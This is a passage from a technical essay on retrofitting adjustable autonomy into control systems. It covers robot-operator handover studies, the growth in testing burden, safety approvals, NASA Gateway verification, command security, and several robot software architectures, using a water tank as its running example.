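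The split also made it easier to hand back control. If the operator used the crane to hold a connector, the camera robot monitored the crane and registered when it was in place, and the other robots went on with the next step. This worked as long as the operator did only the assigned task. If the operator did an extra task first or undid earlier work, the team lost its coordination. Sellner and colleagues called handling such cases an open research question.

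#### Deciding when to ask

The robots decided whether to ask by comparing expected times. In simplified form, the expected time if the robot makes the next attempt is

E_robot = p·t_success + (1 − p)·(t_failure + E_next)

where p is the robot's chance of success, t_success and t_failure are the average times for successful and failed attempts, and E_next is the expected time to finish after a failure, with whoever would then be faster. The software made the same calculation for the operator and chose the lower result. It took the figures from earlier attempts and used separate ones for each number of previous failures, because a robot that had just failed was more likely to fail again.

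Suppose a robot takes 2 minutes to dock when it succeeds and 4 minutes when it fails, and the operator always succeeds in 5. If the robot's chance of success is 75%, letting it try first takes 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (4 + 5) = 3.75 minutes on average, so it tries. If its chance after one failure is only 30%, trying again before handing over to the operator would take 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9 minutes on average, so it asks for help. The two choices take the same average time when the robot's chance of success is 4/7, or about 57%.

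For a new operator, the software used a learning curve to predict how long the next attempt at a task would take. After 15 to 20 attempts, it treated the operator as an expert and used the average time instead.

Operators rarely gave control back voluntarily, so the software asked for it back mainly by counting an attempt as failed if it took much longer than usual. An operator who wanted to give up a task could not, because the software would again calculate that the operator was faster and return the task. The software also did not track operators' workload, so it could ask the same operator for help with several tasks at once.

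#### Speed and reliability

Sellner and colleagues compared four ways of working: full autonomy, teleoperation, a mode in which only the robots could start a handover, and one in which the operator could too. They had hoped to use newcomers as operators, but these were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training, so two members of the project did the trials instead. Each built one side of the frame 12 times by teleoperation, 16 times with only the robots able to start a handover, and 20 times with both able to. The robots also made 24 attempts alone.

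Teleoperation took 729 to 911 seconds per side, and the three other modes took 437 to 492. But full autonomy succeeded 75% of the time, while teleoperation averaged 96%. If the four sides of a frame succeed independently, full autonomy would complete a whole frame about 32% of the time and teleoperation about 85%.

The two intermediate modes were nearly as fast as full autonomy and generally more reliable, especially when the operator could step in. When only the robots could start a handover, one operator's success rate was no better than the robots' own. A robot can ask for help only with failures it detects, so relying on it to start handovers is a poor fit for an old machine with few sensors. The times leave out failed runs, which makes the less reliable modes look better than they were, and two expert users are too few to draw strong conclusions about operators in general.

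### Catching up after an interruption

An operator who answers a call for help first has to work out what has happened. Sellner and colleagues tested ways to speed this up in a study of 32 people. Participants played a video game between trials so that they would not be following the robots. In each trial, they saw a recording of a failed docking and chose which of seven errors had occurred. The researchers varied the length of the replay (a still picture, or 5, 10 or 20 seconds) and the display, which showed the camera robot's video alone, with a drawing of the beam and connector, with two more videos, or with both.

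People answered fastest with the single video and the drawing, after a replay of 5 to 10 seconds. They were most accurate after a 20-second replay and with the additional videos. The times for the 20-second replay need some caution, because nobody could answer until it had finished. But this wait makes the advantage of a short replay over a still picture more convincing, since people were faster even though they had to watch the replay first.

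A wrong diagnosis can waste far more time than the ten seconds saved, because the operator then starts the wrong repair. The test measured only the time taken to choose an error, so it doesn't show which display would have got the robots working again soonest.

Replaying the last ten seconds would be of little use on the tank, because the level rises by little more than a litre in that time even with the pump at its maximum. A replay of the last ten minutes, compressed into ten seconds, would show whether the level had been falling since the last change of step. To add this, the engineer needs to store the readings, because the original program overwrites them.

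### Who may switch

When one operator controls one robot, the operator can usually start every handover. Chiou (2017), in *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-based Control System*, tested whether it helps to let the robot start them too. The robot was a small wheeled vehicle with a camera and a laser range finder. The operator, who could see it only through a screen, either drove it with a joystick or clicked on a map and let it drive there by itself.

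In the first main experiment, 24 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back, and 23 produced usable data. Each person did one run with a joystick, one with autonomous driving, and one in which they could switch between the two at any time. The order of the runs varied so that practice would not favour one mode. Twice in each run, artificial noise in the laser readings made autonomous driving worse. In another part of the maze, also twice per run, the operator had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same object from different angles, which made joystick driving worse.

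For the next experiment, 16 of the same people came back to the same maze. In one run only the robot could switch, and in the other both could. Finally, 12 people drove a real robot through offices and a corridor in a mock search for victims and hazards. The average times in seconds were:

| Experiment | Joystick only | Autonomous only | Operator switches | Robot switches | Either switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
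| Simulated maze, 23 people | 430 | 484 | 414 | | |
| Simulated maze, 16 of them again | | | 419 (from the first experiment) | 392 | 374 |
| Real offices, 12 people | 366 | | 328 | | 350 |

Being able to switch clearly helped. In the first experiment it saved only 16 seconds compared with the joystick, but it cut average collisions from 2.4 to 0.6. People switched about ten times per run, and one did so 37 times. The number of switches had no measurable relation to performance, so people probably made some switches out of habit or because they wanted to be in control.

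The evidence for letting the robot switch is weaker. In the maze, people were fastest when both they and the robot could switch, but they had driven the same course before, and Chiou acknowledges that practice may explain part of the gain. In the offices, times when both could switch did not differ significantly from times in either of the other modes.

#### Fighting over the controls

The reason probably lies in how the robot decided to switch. A route planner ran in the background and calculated how fast a good driver would be moving towards the goal. The software subtracted the robot's actual speed and smoothed the difference:

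E_t = 0.06·e_t + 0.94·E_(t−1)

Here e_t is the latest difference and E_t the smoothed one. An early version switched whenever E_t exceeded 0.07 metres per second. If the robot stood still and e_t stayed at its maximum of 0.1, E_t took 20 readings to pass that threshold. In a small trial, this version switched far too often. Chiou then replaced the fixed threshold with graded rules and added an exception for reversing, because a robot that is backing up is probably getting out of a corner.

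In the offices, some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or manoeuvred slowly past a box in a doorway. The software detected only a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back. Runs averaged 15.1 switches when both the robot and the operator could switch, and 9.1 when only the operator could. The robot started 3.4 of the 15.1. If the operator reversed each of those, the robot's switches and the reversals would total 6.8, close to the six extra switches. A pause of 3.2 seconds between the robot's switches did not prevent the conflict, because reading a sign takes longer than that.

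Chiou's remedy is software that takes more of the situation into account, such as whether the operator is exploring, but this is hard to add to an existing system. It is simpler to have the software propose a switch and act alone only if the operator does not respond in time. The time limit can be based on how quickly the machine's state changes. For example, a pump left at 5 litres a minute takes seven and a half minutes to fill the tank from 60 litres to the brim, so the program can wait two minutes for an answer and still have time to take back control of the pump.

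## Testing, approving and securing the changed system

The tank's original program was either running or stopped, so its engineers had only two situations to test. After the retrofit, the pump, the heater and the inlet valve can each be in manual mode, in automatic mode or out for maintenance. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations, and someone has to show that the tank is safe in all of them.

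### How the number of tests grows

Changes between configurations also need testing, because some faults appear only during a change. The pump that jumped after a handover had worked properly in both manual and automatic mode. From each of the 27 configurations, an operator can switch any one of the three subsystems to either of two other modes, which makes 27 × 6 = 162 possible changes. In general, n subsystems with m modes each have mⁿ configurations and mⁿ × n(m − 1) changes of one subsystem at a time.

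Eight subsystems with three modes each give 6,561 configurations and 104,976 changes. If each change takes ten minutes to test, the tank needs 27 hours of testing and the larger plant needs two years of continuous testing. These tests cover only one water level, and a change that is safe at 60 litres may be dangerous at 42.

The simplest way to reduce the work is to forbid some combinations. On the tank, the engineer could require the pump and the valve to share a mode, and count switching both as one change. The operator loses little, since running a pump against a valve that someone else has closed is dangerous anyway. A second rule could keep the heater out of use whenever the pump is out for maintenance.

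| | Configurations | Changes of mode |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination | 27 | 162 |
| Pump and valve share a mode | 9 | 36 |
| Also, no heater while the pump is out | 7 | 22 |

The software has to enforce these rules, and the engineer has to test that it does. The rules also don't cover failures. A pump can break down while the heater is on, so the engineer still has to test that case.

### Testing every pair of settings

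If the operators need all 27 configurations, the engineer can test a selection in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. This is called pairwise testing. Nine tests are enough for the tank. Each cell of this table is one test and gives the mode of the valve:

| | Heater manual | Heater automatic | Heater out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pump manual** | manual | automatic | out |
| **Pump automatic** | automatic | out | manual |
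| **Pump out** | out | manual | automatic |

The reduction is much larger for eight subsystems, where 15 tests are enough. The same kind of nine-test table can hold a fourth subsystem, so the engineer can sort the eight into four pairs and give both members of a pair the same mode in each test. These nine tests cover all nine combinations of modes for any two subsystems from different pairs. Within each pair, they cover only the combinations in which both modes are equal. Six more tests can cover the six unequal combinations for all four pairs at once.

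Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests from 6,561 to fifteen, but it can miss any fault that needs three particular settings. Suppose the tank's program calculates the inflow from the pump's rate if it controls the pump, and otherwise from the valve's position if it controls the valve. If either is out for maintenance, it uses an inflow of zero. When the operator controls both, the program keeps using its last inflow figure and sets the heater's power for the wrong amount of water. This fault appears only when the pump and valve are in manual and the heater is in automatic, and none of the nine tests includes that combination.

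Pairwise tests of configurations also provide little evidence about switching between configurations, or about faults that depend on timing or the water level. Forbidden combinations make the tests harder to design. If the heater must be off while the pump is out, two of the nine tests are no longer allowed. Dropping them would remove the only test of an automatic heater with a manual valve, so the engineer has to put that pair into a new test.

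### Faults that depend on timing

A new operator interface can cause a deadlock, in which two pieces of software wait for each other forever. For example, the program might not open the valve until the operator releases the pump, while the interface will not release the pump until the valve is open. Each rule looks sensible on its own. The deadlock may require such exact timing that hundreds of tests never produce it.

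Model checking is better at finding such faults. It explores every state that a simplified model of the software can reach. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* (Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) reports that researchers used it on part of Deep Space 1's Remote Agent and found several timing errors that ordinary testing had missed. An error of the same kind, in a part of the software they had not checked, later caused a deadlock during the flight.

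Model checking is also difficult because the number of states in the model multiplies, just as the number of tank configurations does. The results cover only what is in the model, so they won't account for a drain valve that the engineer left out.

### Why an earlier approval may not carry over

An approval normally rests on a safety argument, a reasoned case that the system is safe enough under stated assumptions. For a system with two fixed modes, the argument often also assumes that a single party controls everything. This assumption may not have been written down, because the system allowed no other arrangement.

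Suppose the tank has an interlock that turns off the heater when the level falls below 40 litres. The original engineers made it active only in automatic mode. This was reasonable because the only alternative to automatic mode was to stop the program, which also turned off the heater.

Now the operator takes over the pump and slows it to 1 litre a minute to spare the bearing, while the program keeps the water warm.

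1. The program leaves automatic mode, because it no longer controls the whole tank. The interlock becomes inactive.
2. The tank loses 3 litres a minute and gains 1, so the level falls from 60 litres to 40 in ten minutes.
3. The heating element is exposed, and the heater is still on.

The manual command is harmless if the heater is off, since the worst result is an empty tank after half an hour. Automatic heating is safe while the interlock is active. An engineer who tests them separately will find no fault in either.

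The fix is to make the interlock depend on the heater and the water level, no matter who or what controls the pump. A float switch wired into the heater's power supply would do this without software. But the earlier approval covered the old interlock, so the approvers have to review the new one.

To find other assumptions of this kind, the engineer can identify who or what makes each statement in the safety argument true in each configuration. For example, one statement may be that the valve is open whenever the pump runs. The new pump command checks the valve before the pump starts. If the operator can also close the valve while the pump is running, this check will miss it, and the tank needs another interlock.

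Manual work can also trigger an interlock unnecessarily, as it did when engineers cleared the tubes of NASA's water recovery system. The twenty-minute marker solved this problem by suspending the low-pressure shutdown, but an engineer who finishes after five minutes leaves the equipment without that shutdown for another fifteen. That may be fine in a laboratory with someone standing next to the tubes. Elsewhere, it would be safer to restore the shutdown as soon as the work is finished, or to keep a second shutdown at a lower pressure.

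### Why spacecraft rarely flew such software

Freed and colleagues, several of whom had developed 3T, wanted space missions to use more autonomous software, but they understood why mission managers saw it as an unacceptable risk and refused. NASA first planned for the Remote Agent to control Deep Space 1 for the whole mission, then limited it to partial control during two weeks when little could go wrong. The Earth Observing 1 satellite received its autonomous software only after it had completed its planned mission.

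Some of the distrust arose because the software made decisions too complex for people to inspect easily. People also distrusted it because it was usually either a research product, which rarely met the standard for flight, or custom-built for one mission and first put to real use on that mission. Spacecraft have no equivalent of the repeated test flights in which aircraft makers can try a new autopilot with a pilot ready to take over.

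Freed and colleagues thought a long record of use was probably the best source of trust, and that adjustable autonomy could help build that record. Spacecraft traditionally follow lists of commands with fixed times. A mission manager might first let the software adjust the times, then reorder the actions, then choose between methods, and finally decide which goals to pursue.

This is a good argument, but every intermediate level adds configurations and changes between levels to test, so a mission with three levels needs more tests than a mission with one. In return, engineers can test the higher levels in operation while a person can still go back to a lower one. That works only if going back is reliable, so engineers should probably test the changes to lower autonomy first.

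The water recovery system shows how trust can grow this way. In the first three months, the engineers often commanded individual pumps and valves themselves, and someone watched the controls overnight. They then decided to leave the system unattended at night. Freed and colleagues report that the system ran for 6,684 of the test's 6,768 hours. However, the test took place in a laboratory, where a failure could ruin a membrane but did not endanger a crew.

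### Gateway's autonomous managers

NASA's Gateway project had to solve these problems for a space station orbiting the Moon that would have been empty for long periods. Badger, Hollaway and Taylor (2020) wrote in *When the Eyes Don't Have It* that these empty periods complicated the usual idea of keeping a person in the loop and required major changes to how people and automation interact.

The station's main control software, the Vehicle System Manager, was to coordinate lower-level managers in each module. According to a presentation by Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026), it would be fully autonomous when the station had no crew and no active control from Earth. NASA could then reduce its autonomy to let astronauts and ground controllers share control of the station with it.

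#### Contracts between the parts

The team's main verification tool was the assume-guarantee contract, which states what a part of the system may assume about its inputs and what that part must guarantee in return. A contract for the tank could guarantee that the level rises by 6 to 8 litres a minute if the valve is open and the pump delivers 10 litres a minute. This holds whether a person or the program set the pump to 10, so one contract can cover several configurations. But when the operator slows the pump, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies, so the engineer needs another contract for that case.

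*Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, by Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger, explains how the team broke contracts for the whole station into smaller ones for its components and checked them against models. They wanted to start this early because designers introduce most serious faults early but typically find them late, when repairs cost much more. A retrofit is at a disadvantage because this work has to start late.

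Contracts were also meant to help with the risk that Gateway's module managers would interact in unexpected ways once the complete versions came together at the end of development. Until then, the team could test its software only with simplified versions, because different companies and countries were building the modules. Engineers face the same risk in many retrofits when they connect new software to a closed program, usually without a contract from the program's supplier.

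#### Simulating the timelines

Gateway's software was to follow timelines, sequences of tasks that people would write and check on the ground. They could run for long periods and include many branches and parallel activities. The team considered three ways to check them:

- Model checking would cover every state, but complex timelines could have too many.
- Running the real flight software in a test facility would be very accurate, but only at normal speed or a few times faster. At normal speed, a thousand runs of a 30-day timeline would take 82 years.
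- A simplified simulation could jump from one event to the next and skip the time between them.

Dabney and colleagues chose the simplified simulation and also did a small number of runs on the flight software. Each run draws start times, durations and command failures at random, and the program R2U2 then checks whether the events broke any contract.

Random runs are bad at finding rare problems. If something happens once in 10,000 runs, a thousand runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. The team therefore lets engineers add rare cases by hand and set their probability. If a case has a probability of 1%, a thousand runs are almost certain to include it. But if a fault needs two independent 1% cases at once, the probability is back to 1 in 10,000. Like pairwise testing, the method works best when the engineer can already guess which combinations matter.

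#### Checking during operation

Since no test would cover everything, the team also planned to check contracts while the station was running. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* describes a monitor that feeds telemetry to R2U2 and responds when R2U2 detects a violation.

Dabney and colleagues compare three places where a monitor can get its data. A monitor inside the control software can access everything but may disturb the software. A monitor that reads the messages between programs is more separate but adds to their traffic. A monitor that reads the hardware's data lines disturbs the software least. It suits an old closed program best, but it can read only what the program already sends.

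A monitor's limits can also be wrong. On SpaceX's first operational crew launch in November 2020, three heater sensors gave readings outside their permitted range. The heaters were working correctly, but the limit was too strict. Adjustable autonomy makes false alarms like these more likely if the engineer bases the limits on automatic operation, because people run equipment at settings the program never used.

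Changing data instead of code can avoid some work on flight software. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* describes how the team used the existing planning software to combine simpler behaviours into a response to unexpected loss of contact with Earth. This helped because the schedule limited changes to the flight software. The new combination still needs testing, since two approved behaviours can be unsafe together.

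#### The station's present status

None of this has been tested in flight. NASA announced on 24 March 2026 that it intended to pause Gateway in its current form and focus on a base on the Moon's surface. According to *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026), the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, was careful to say that the station was not cancelled and that NASA could return to it later.

In April, NASA ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on the station's first living module, as Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) reports. The module had widespread corrosion, and NASA's inspector general estimated that Gateway would not have been operational before 2032. In August, NASA and the company announced that they would reuse technology from the module in three demonstration missions on the lunar surface. They want to develop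 autonomy there, among other technologies, but it is unclear whether this includes the Vehicle System Manager.

Gateway provides a careful method for verifying adjustable autonomy and some evidence that the tools work together, but no evidence about how often a crew and the software would have interfered with each other.

### Securing the new commands and data

Before the retrofit, anyone who wanted to flood the tank had to go to it. If the engineer puts the new pump command on a network, anyone who can reach that network may be able to send it. At 10 litres a minute, a tank already holding 60 litres overflows in just over two minutes.

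Each new command route needs authentication, a way to check who sent a command. A password at the operator's screen is not enough if the pump accepts the same message from any other computer. The pump's controller, or a device directly in front of it, has to authenticate each message. It also has to reject old messages, or an attacker could record a genuine order to run the pump at 10 and send it again at night.

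The route also needs limits on what each person can do. The operator on shift might be allowed to set any rate up to 10, while an engineer at home could set at most 3 or only read the level. The right to change the level of autonomy needs its own limit, because switching a subsystem to manual can turn off automatic protection. For example, an attacker who can set the marker that suspended the water system's shutdown can remove that protection without sending any command to a pump.

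The system should record who sent each command, when, and what mode it was in at the time. This record helps investigators after an accident and lets the next operator see, for example, that a pump is running slowly because of its bearing. It should be kept on a separate machine so that someone who takes over the controller can't erase it.

Old control equipment often cannot check or record commands. Modbus, a communication protocol from 1979 that is still common in industry, originally had no way to verify who sent a command. An old controller may also have too little memory or processing power to run such checks. An engineer can put a newer device in front of the controller to check and record commands, but this works only if commands cannot bypass the device. The device can also fail, so the operator needs a local switch that works without it.

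Exported data carries less risk than commands, especially if the hardware can send it in only one direction. It still needs protection from tampering. If an attacker changes the displayed level from 60 litres to 30, even a well-trained operator may send a genuine command that overfills the tank.

Security also adds testing work for as long as the system is in use. The original program could run unchanged for years on an isolated computer. Once the system is connected to a network, its new software needs regular security updates, and after each one the engineer has to decide which of the 27 configurations and 162 changes to test again.

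## Wrapping, partly rebuilding or redesigning the system

Every change to the tank's controller adds tests and may need a new approval, so the engineer has reason to change as little as possible. The smallest change is to add a wrapper, which is software around the old program that translates its commands and data without changing the program itself. A larger change is to keep the skills and replace the task layer above them, which is the software that chooses and orders the steps. The largest is to redesign the whole system, including any hardware that hinders adjustable autonomy.

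For the original tank with its closed program, the three remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | What the engineer changes | What the operator can then do | What remains impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | The connections between the program and the devices | Run the pump by hand while the program heats the water, and compare the level with a forecast | Making the program skip or reorder its steps, or always knowing its current step |
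| New task layer | The software that orders the steps | Fill the tank with a hose and have the software start heating at once, with the goal and deadline on display | Separating two devices that one skill controls together, or detecting a change that no sensor measures |
| Full redesign | Anything, including pumps, valves and sensors | Take over any step or device that the new design allows for | Relying on the old system's approval and record of use |

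### Wrapping the old program

The tank's wrapper would sit between the program's computer and the devices. It would contain the cut-off for high water, the forecast and the selector that passes on the operator's pump rate. If the wrapper fails, a switch can reconnect the program directly to its devices, and the tank works as it did before. This makes wrapping easier to undo than partly rebuilding or redesigning the system.

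A wrapper can work around some of the program's rigidity. If the program always pumps for five minutes and an operator has already filled the tank with a hose, the wrapper can hold the pump at 3 litres a minute for that time so the tank doesn't overflow. But the operator still has to wait out the five minutes before heating starts.

The engineer could also have the wrapper alter the sensor readings that the program receives. If the wrapper sends the program a level of 60 litres while the operator runs the pump by hand, the program calculates no shortfall. Its integral then stays constant, which prevents the windup that made the pump jump to its limit after a handover.

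This trick doesn't require opening the program, but it disables any protection in the program that depends on the water level. If it really falls below 40 litres, the program still reads 60 and leaves the heater on. The engineer should use this trick only if a separate float switch protects the heater.

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes two wrappers with very different results. The team's system lets one operator supervise several robots of different makes. It runs on ROS 2, the newer version of the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for exchanging messages between robot programs. One of the robots, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, has closed software for avoiding obstacles. A driver program translates between Spot's own interface and ROS 2, so the team's route planner can send Spot a nearby target and let the closed software get it there. The team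 found that this fitted in well.

The other wrapper was a bridge between ROS 2 and the older ROS 1, which the team's three ANYmal walking robots used internally. The bridge caused delays and timing problems, and Oberacker and colleagues advise against combining the two versions. Part of the trouble was that the position of every part of every robot had to match in both versions, which allows very little delay. Delay mattered less for Spot's driver, since a target a short way ahead is still useful if it arrives slightly late.

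### Keeping the skills and replacing the layer above

To replace only the task layer, the engineer needs skills that work without it. A program written as a single piece has no such skills, but the hardware may provide some. Suppose the tank had a separate level controller and thermostat, and the old program only switched them on and sent them targets. The engineer could then replace that program with a sequencer and keep both controllers. But if the level controller moves the pump and the inlet valve together, no new task layer can control them separately.

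The simplest version of this remedy changes only where a skill gets its target. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, tried it at Brigham Young University, where they adapted an existing method of robot control to work at several levels of autonomy. Their robots used a ring of 16 sonars to measure distances. At each step, the robot received an input vector, which is a proposed direction and speed. The seven sonars that pointed closest to that direction then voted on it:

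- A sonar that measured more than 65 inches of free space voted for its own direction, with a weight P.
- A sonar that measured between 40 and 65 inches did not affect the result.
- A sonar that measured a distance d of 40 inches or less voted against its direction, with the value R × (d − 40)/40.

P and R were larger for the sonars in the middle. The robot added the votes to the input vector, which had a weight of 1.4, and took the direction of the sum. A separate check rejected this direction if it would soon take the robot outside the space the sonars had found to be free.

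Suppose the input points straight ahead with a magnitude of 1, and an obstacle is 20 inches in front of the robot. The middle sonar has R = 0.8, so its vote is 0.8 × (20 − 40)/40 = −0.4. The three sonars on the left measure plenty of free space, and their votes are 1.0, 0.45 and 0.1. The three on the right don't affect the result. The sum points about 19 degrees to the left, so the robot begins to steer round the obstacle.

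This calculation was the same whoever or whatever supplied the input. In teleoperation, the input came from a joystick. At the next level, it came from icons the operator placed on a map to mark goals, directions and places to avoid. At the highest level, the input always pointed straight ahead and the robot wandered about. The operator could load more control programs onto a robot and switch between them while it was running.

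Crandall and Goodrich had a working prototype with these three levels but reported no measurements of speed, errors or workload. They thought the voting made driving by joystick less work, but left confirmation to later research. The highest level was not very useful, because a robot that wanders without a goal can explore but can't carry out an errand.

On the tank, the equivalent would be letting an operator, a timetable or the program supply the target level. This takes little work because the level controller already accepts a target. But it doesn't help an operator who wants to set the pump's rate to protect a bearing, since the controller still sets the rate.

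### FlexBE: permission at each transition

A task layer with several steps also needs a way to decide which steps can start without a person. In FlexBE, the Flexible Behavior Engine, this depends on the transitions between steps. According to *Flexible Behavior Trees* (2022), Team ViGIR developed FlexBE for the DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2012 to 2015, where a supervisor had to be able to interrupt a robot and rearrange its behaviour as conditions changed. The team built it by extending SMACH, an earlier tool that did not suit this kind of teamwork.

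A FlexBE behaviour is a state machine. Each state carries out an action and ends with one of several outcomes, and each outcome leads to another state. The engineer sets how much autonomy each transition requires. For example, filling the tank could end in "full" or "timed out". The transition from "full" to heating might require low autonomy, and the one from "timed out" to starting a backup pump might require high autonomy. If the operator has set the system to low autonomy, it reports the time-out and waits for permission to start the backup pump, whereas at high autonomy it starts the pump immediately.

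This way, a single setting controls many transitions, and the operator can change it during a task. In NASA's procedures, by contrast, the user chose "consent" before the run for an instruction, a step or a procedure.

The operator can also change the behaviour while it runs, for instance by adding a bearing check between filling and heating. But the autonomy setting only affects what happens between states. To adjust the pump during filling, the operator still needs a skill that accepts a pump rate.

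Other teams have used FlexBE too. *Design and Deployment of an Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicle for Urban Firefighting* (2021) describes a robot that had to find a heat source in a building and shoot a litre of water at it in a competition. Its user could set the autonomy level for the transitions. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, Calvert (2026) calls FlexBE a "particularly important precedent" because it made it normal to change a behaviour during operation. But he points out that the evidence in the original FlexBE paper is qualitative. The paper describes successful examples and use in competition, without comparable figures for speed, reliability or the effort of writing a behaviour.

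### Changing the goal during a task

The task layer can also be a planner that takes instructions in ordinary language. Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues built one for two robot arms that take apart electric vehicle batteries (*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly*, 2025). Battery packs vary so much between models that writing a new program for each is impractical.

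The planner works in five stages:

1. A vision program finds the parts, such as screws, cables and cells, and lists them as text with their positions.
2. The operator types a request, such as removing only the cell on the left.
3. A language model writes up to six candidate lists of parts to remove, in order. It adds parts that have to come off first, such as the screws on top of a cell.
4. The same model, with different instructions, checks the candidates and chooses one that follows the rules.
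5. An ordinary program deletes any item that does not appear in the original list of parts.

Ordinary motion-planning software then moves the arms.

The operator can choose how much of the planning to do. They can write the complete order, name a few steps or a target and let the planner fill in the rest, or state only a goal. They can also interrupt the arms and enter a new request, and the system plans again without restarting.

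The group tested the planning on 200 real scenes with 600 requests. A single answer from the model gave a completely correct sequence 76.1% of the time. Using six candidates and both checks raised this to 82.4%, but increased the average time from 5.6 to 32.7 seconds. The first item on the list was correct 89.4% of the time.

Seven people with no experience of controlling robots then made two requests each, and the system planned all 14 as they intended. At an 82.4% success rate, 14 correct plans in a row would happen about 7% of the time. The participants may have made easier requests than those in the larger test, or judged the plans less strictly. On average, participants took 198 seconds to get a correct plan and press "Go". An expert who typed in the coordinates took 300 seconds, but this figure comes from only three runs, and Erdogan and colleagues do not treat it as a controlled comparison.

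None of these figures measures a change of goal during execution, because participants approved their plans before the arms moved and were not asked to interrupt them. Interrupting is harder because the arms may have half-removed a part when the new request arrives, and they must be kept safe during the 33 seconds of planning. The planner's checks also compare only text, so they can't detect when an arm can't reach a screw. The group plans to add checks for reach and collisions, and to have the system look at the scene again before each grasp.

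The same kind of planner would be fast enough for the tank, which gains less than 4 litres in 33 seconds of filling, but too slow to use as an emergency stop.

### Redesigning the system around intervention

Calvert's dissertation describes the redesign of humanoid robot software that engineers at the research institute IHMC developed over about ten years and on several robots. From 2016 to 2019, the robots' behaviours were hard-coded. By 2022, an operator could edit a sequence of actions while the robot was running.

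In the current version, a behaviour is a tree of actions, conditions and perception steps that runs on the robot, so the robot can carry it out without a network connection. The operator's screen keeps a synchronised copy. To correct a reach for a door handle, the operator can select that action, move a virtual hand on the screen, preview the motion and run the action again. The design follows the method of Johnson and colleagues and requires that people can see what the robot is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it.

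The robots' results include:

- The robot Nadia got through a push door in 14 seconds in 2024.
- The robot Alex approached and opened a push door 11 times in a row, and a pull door 12 times in a row.
- A Unitree H1-2 robot opened a pull door 32 times in a row from a standing start.
- An expert went from an empty sequence to the first autonomous success at a new door behaviour in under two hours of active work.

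These 11 successes in a row are a good result but limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeds only 76% of the time would still complete about one in 20 such series without a failure. The repeated tests also ended once the door was open, so they did not cover walking through it. In another run in 2024, Nadia got through two doors and fell after opening a third.

It is also hard to tell how much of the speed comes from the new software. An older hard-coded behaviour took 106 seconds to get an Atlas robot through a pull door in 2021, but pull doors take longer because the robot has to keep clear of the door. Calvert did not test other existing tools on the same robots. The two hours also apply to an expert using a library of actions that took years to build.

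Redesigning a tank's control system would take far less work than redesigning a humanoid robot's. The redesign could add a flow meter, a sensor on the drain valve and separate controls for every device. But the engineer would have to replace a program that may have run safely for years with one that has no record of safe operation.

### Lessons from the Subterranean Challenge

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which held its final in 2021, a single operator supervised a team of robots that explored unknown underground spaces. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University redesigned their software afterwards. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024) presents several lessons from the experience, three of which matter most for a retrofit.

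The first lesson is that the operator must be able to adjust each robot's autonomy. The design has four modes, in which the operator can drive the robot directly, drive it with software that steers around obstacles, give it a destination, or let it explore by itself.

They also concluded that commands need a central control flow to prevent conflicts. Every command from a base station first reaches a gatekeeper on the robot, which accepts commands from only one station at a time. If a station locks the robot, no other station can take control until the first one releases the lock. Next, a behaviour tree checks whether the requested mode is possible. For example, it rejects a request for assisted driving if the robot has not yet worked out its position. Finally, a switch called a mux passes on the commands for the chosen mode and blocks the rest.

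A similar lock on the tank would need an expiry time, as manual commands do, in case a control station loses its connection while holding the lock.

The other lesson is to build the system from modules that engineers can replace or add separately. To make a robot move out of another's way, for instance, an engineer writes the new movement as a module, connects it to the mux, and adds to the behaviour tree a condition for starting it. The rest of the software stays the same, although the new mode adds more cases to test.

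This design is sensible and addresses problems the team had met in competition, where people had to remind the operator about certain tasks and the configuration files made it hard to change the robots at short notice. But Sriganesh and colleagues give no measurements of the new system. Their claim that it reduces the operator's workload and speeds up development is based on the design, and they left reports from the field to later work.

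### MOSAIC: one operator and several robots

MOSAIC has three levels of control, and its developers did measure how they worked in the field. The operator can change the level of one robot or of the whole team at any time:

- At mission level, the robots choose their own objectives from a shared map. Each robot scores the objectives by how well it can do them, how far away they are and how much battery they would use. It then claims one that no other robot has scored higher.
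- At task level, the operator sends a robot to a position or starts a prepared action, such as digging a small trench.
- At driver level, the operator moves the robot or its arm directly. The software may still stop it from walking into an obstacle, but starts nothing by itself.

The final test took place in a quarry in Switzerland in February 2025 and lasted 40 minutes. The robots had to map the site and examine rocks and patches of coloured sand, as if they were looking for resources on the Moon. Water had damaged one of the five robots earlier in the campaign, so four took part. The missing robot was the only one that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark them by hand.

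Oberacker and colleagues report a task success rate of 82.3%. This refers to the scientific measurements, of which the robots completed 14 out of 17. They also report an autonomy ratio of 86%:

autonomy ratio = N/(N + I)

N is the time the robots spent planning or working on objectives autonomously, and I is the time the operator spent teleoperating them and fixing problems. Neither includes idle time, so a robot standing still doesn't lower the ratio.

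The operator was busy for 78.2% of the mission, even though the autonomy ratio was 86%. Teleoperation took 31.4% of the time, active monitoring 27.3% and fixing problems 19.5%. Each robot needed unscheduled manual control for 8.45% of the time on average, which for four robots adds up to about 34% of one person's time. At the same rate, ten robots would need 84.5%, not counting monitoring or fixing problems. The team plans to have two or three operators manage about ten robots.

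The test shows that people can use all three levels in one mission and that the team could continue without one of its robots. It did not include a comparison with a fixed level, so it does not measure how much the adjustable levels contributed.

### Does modular software solve the problem?

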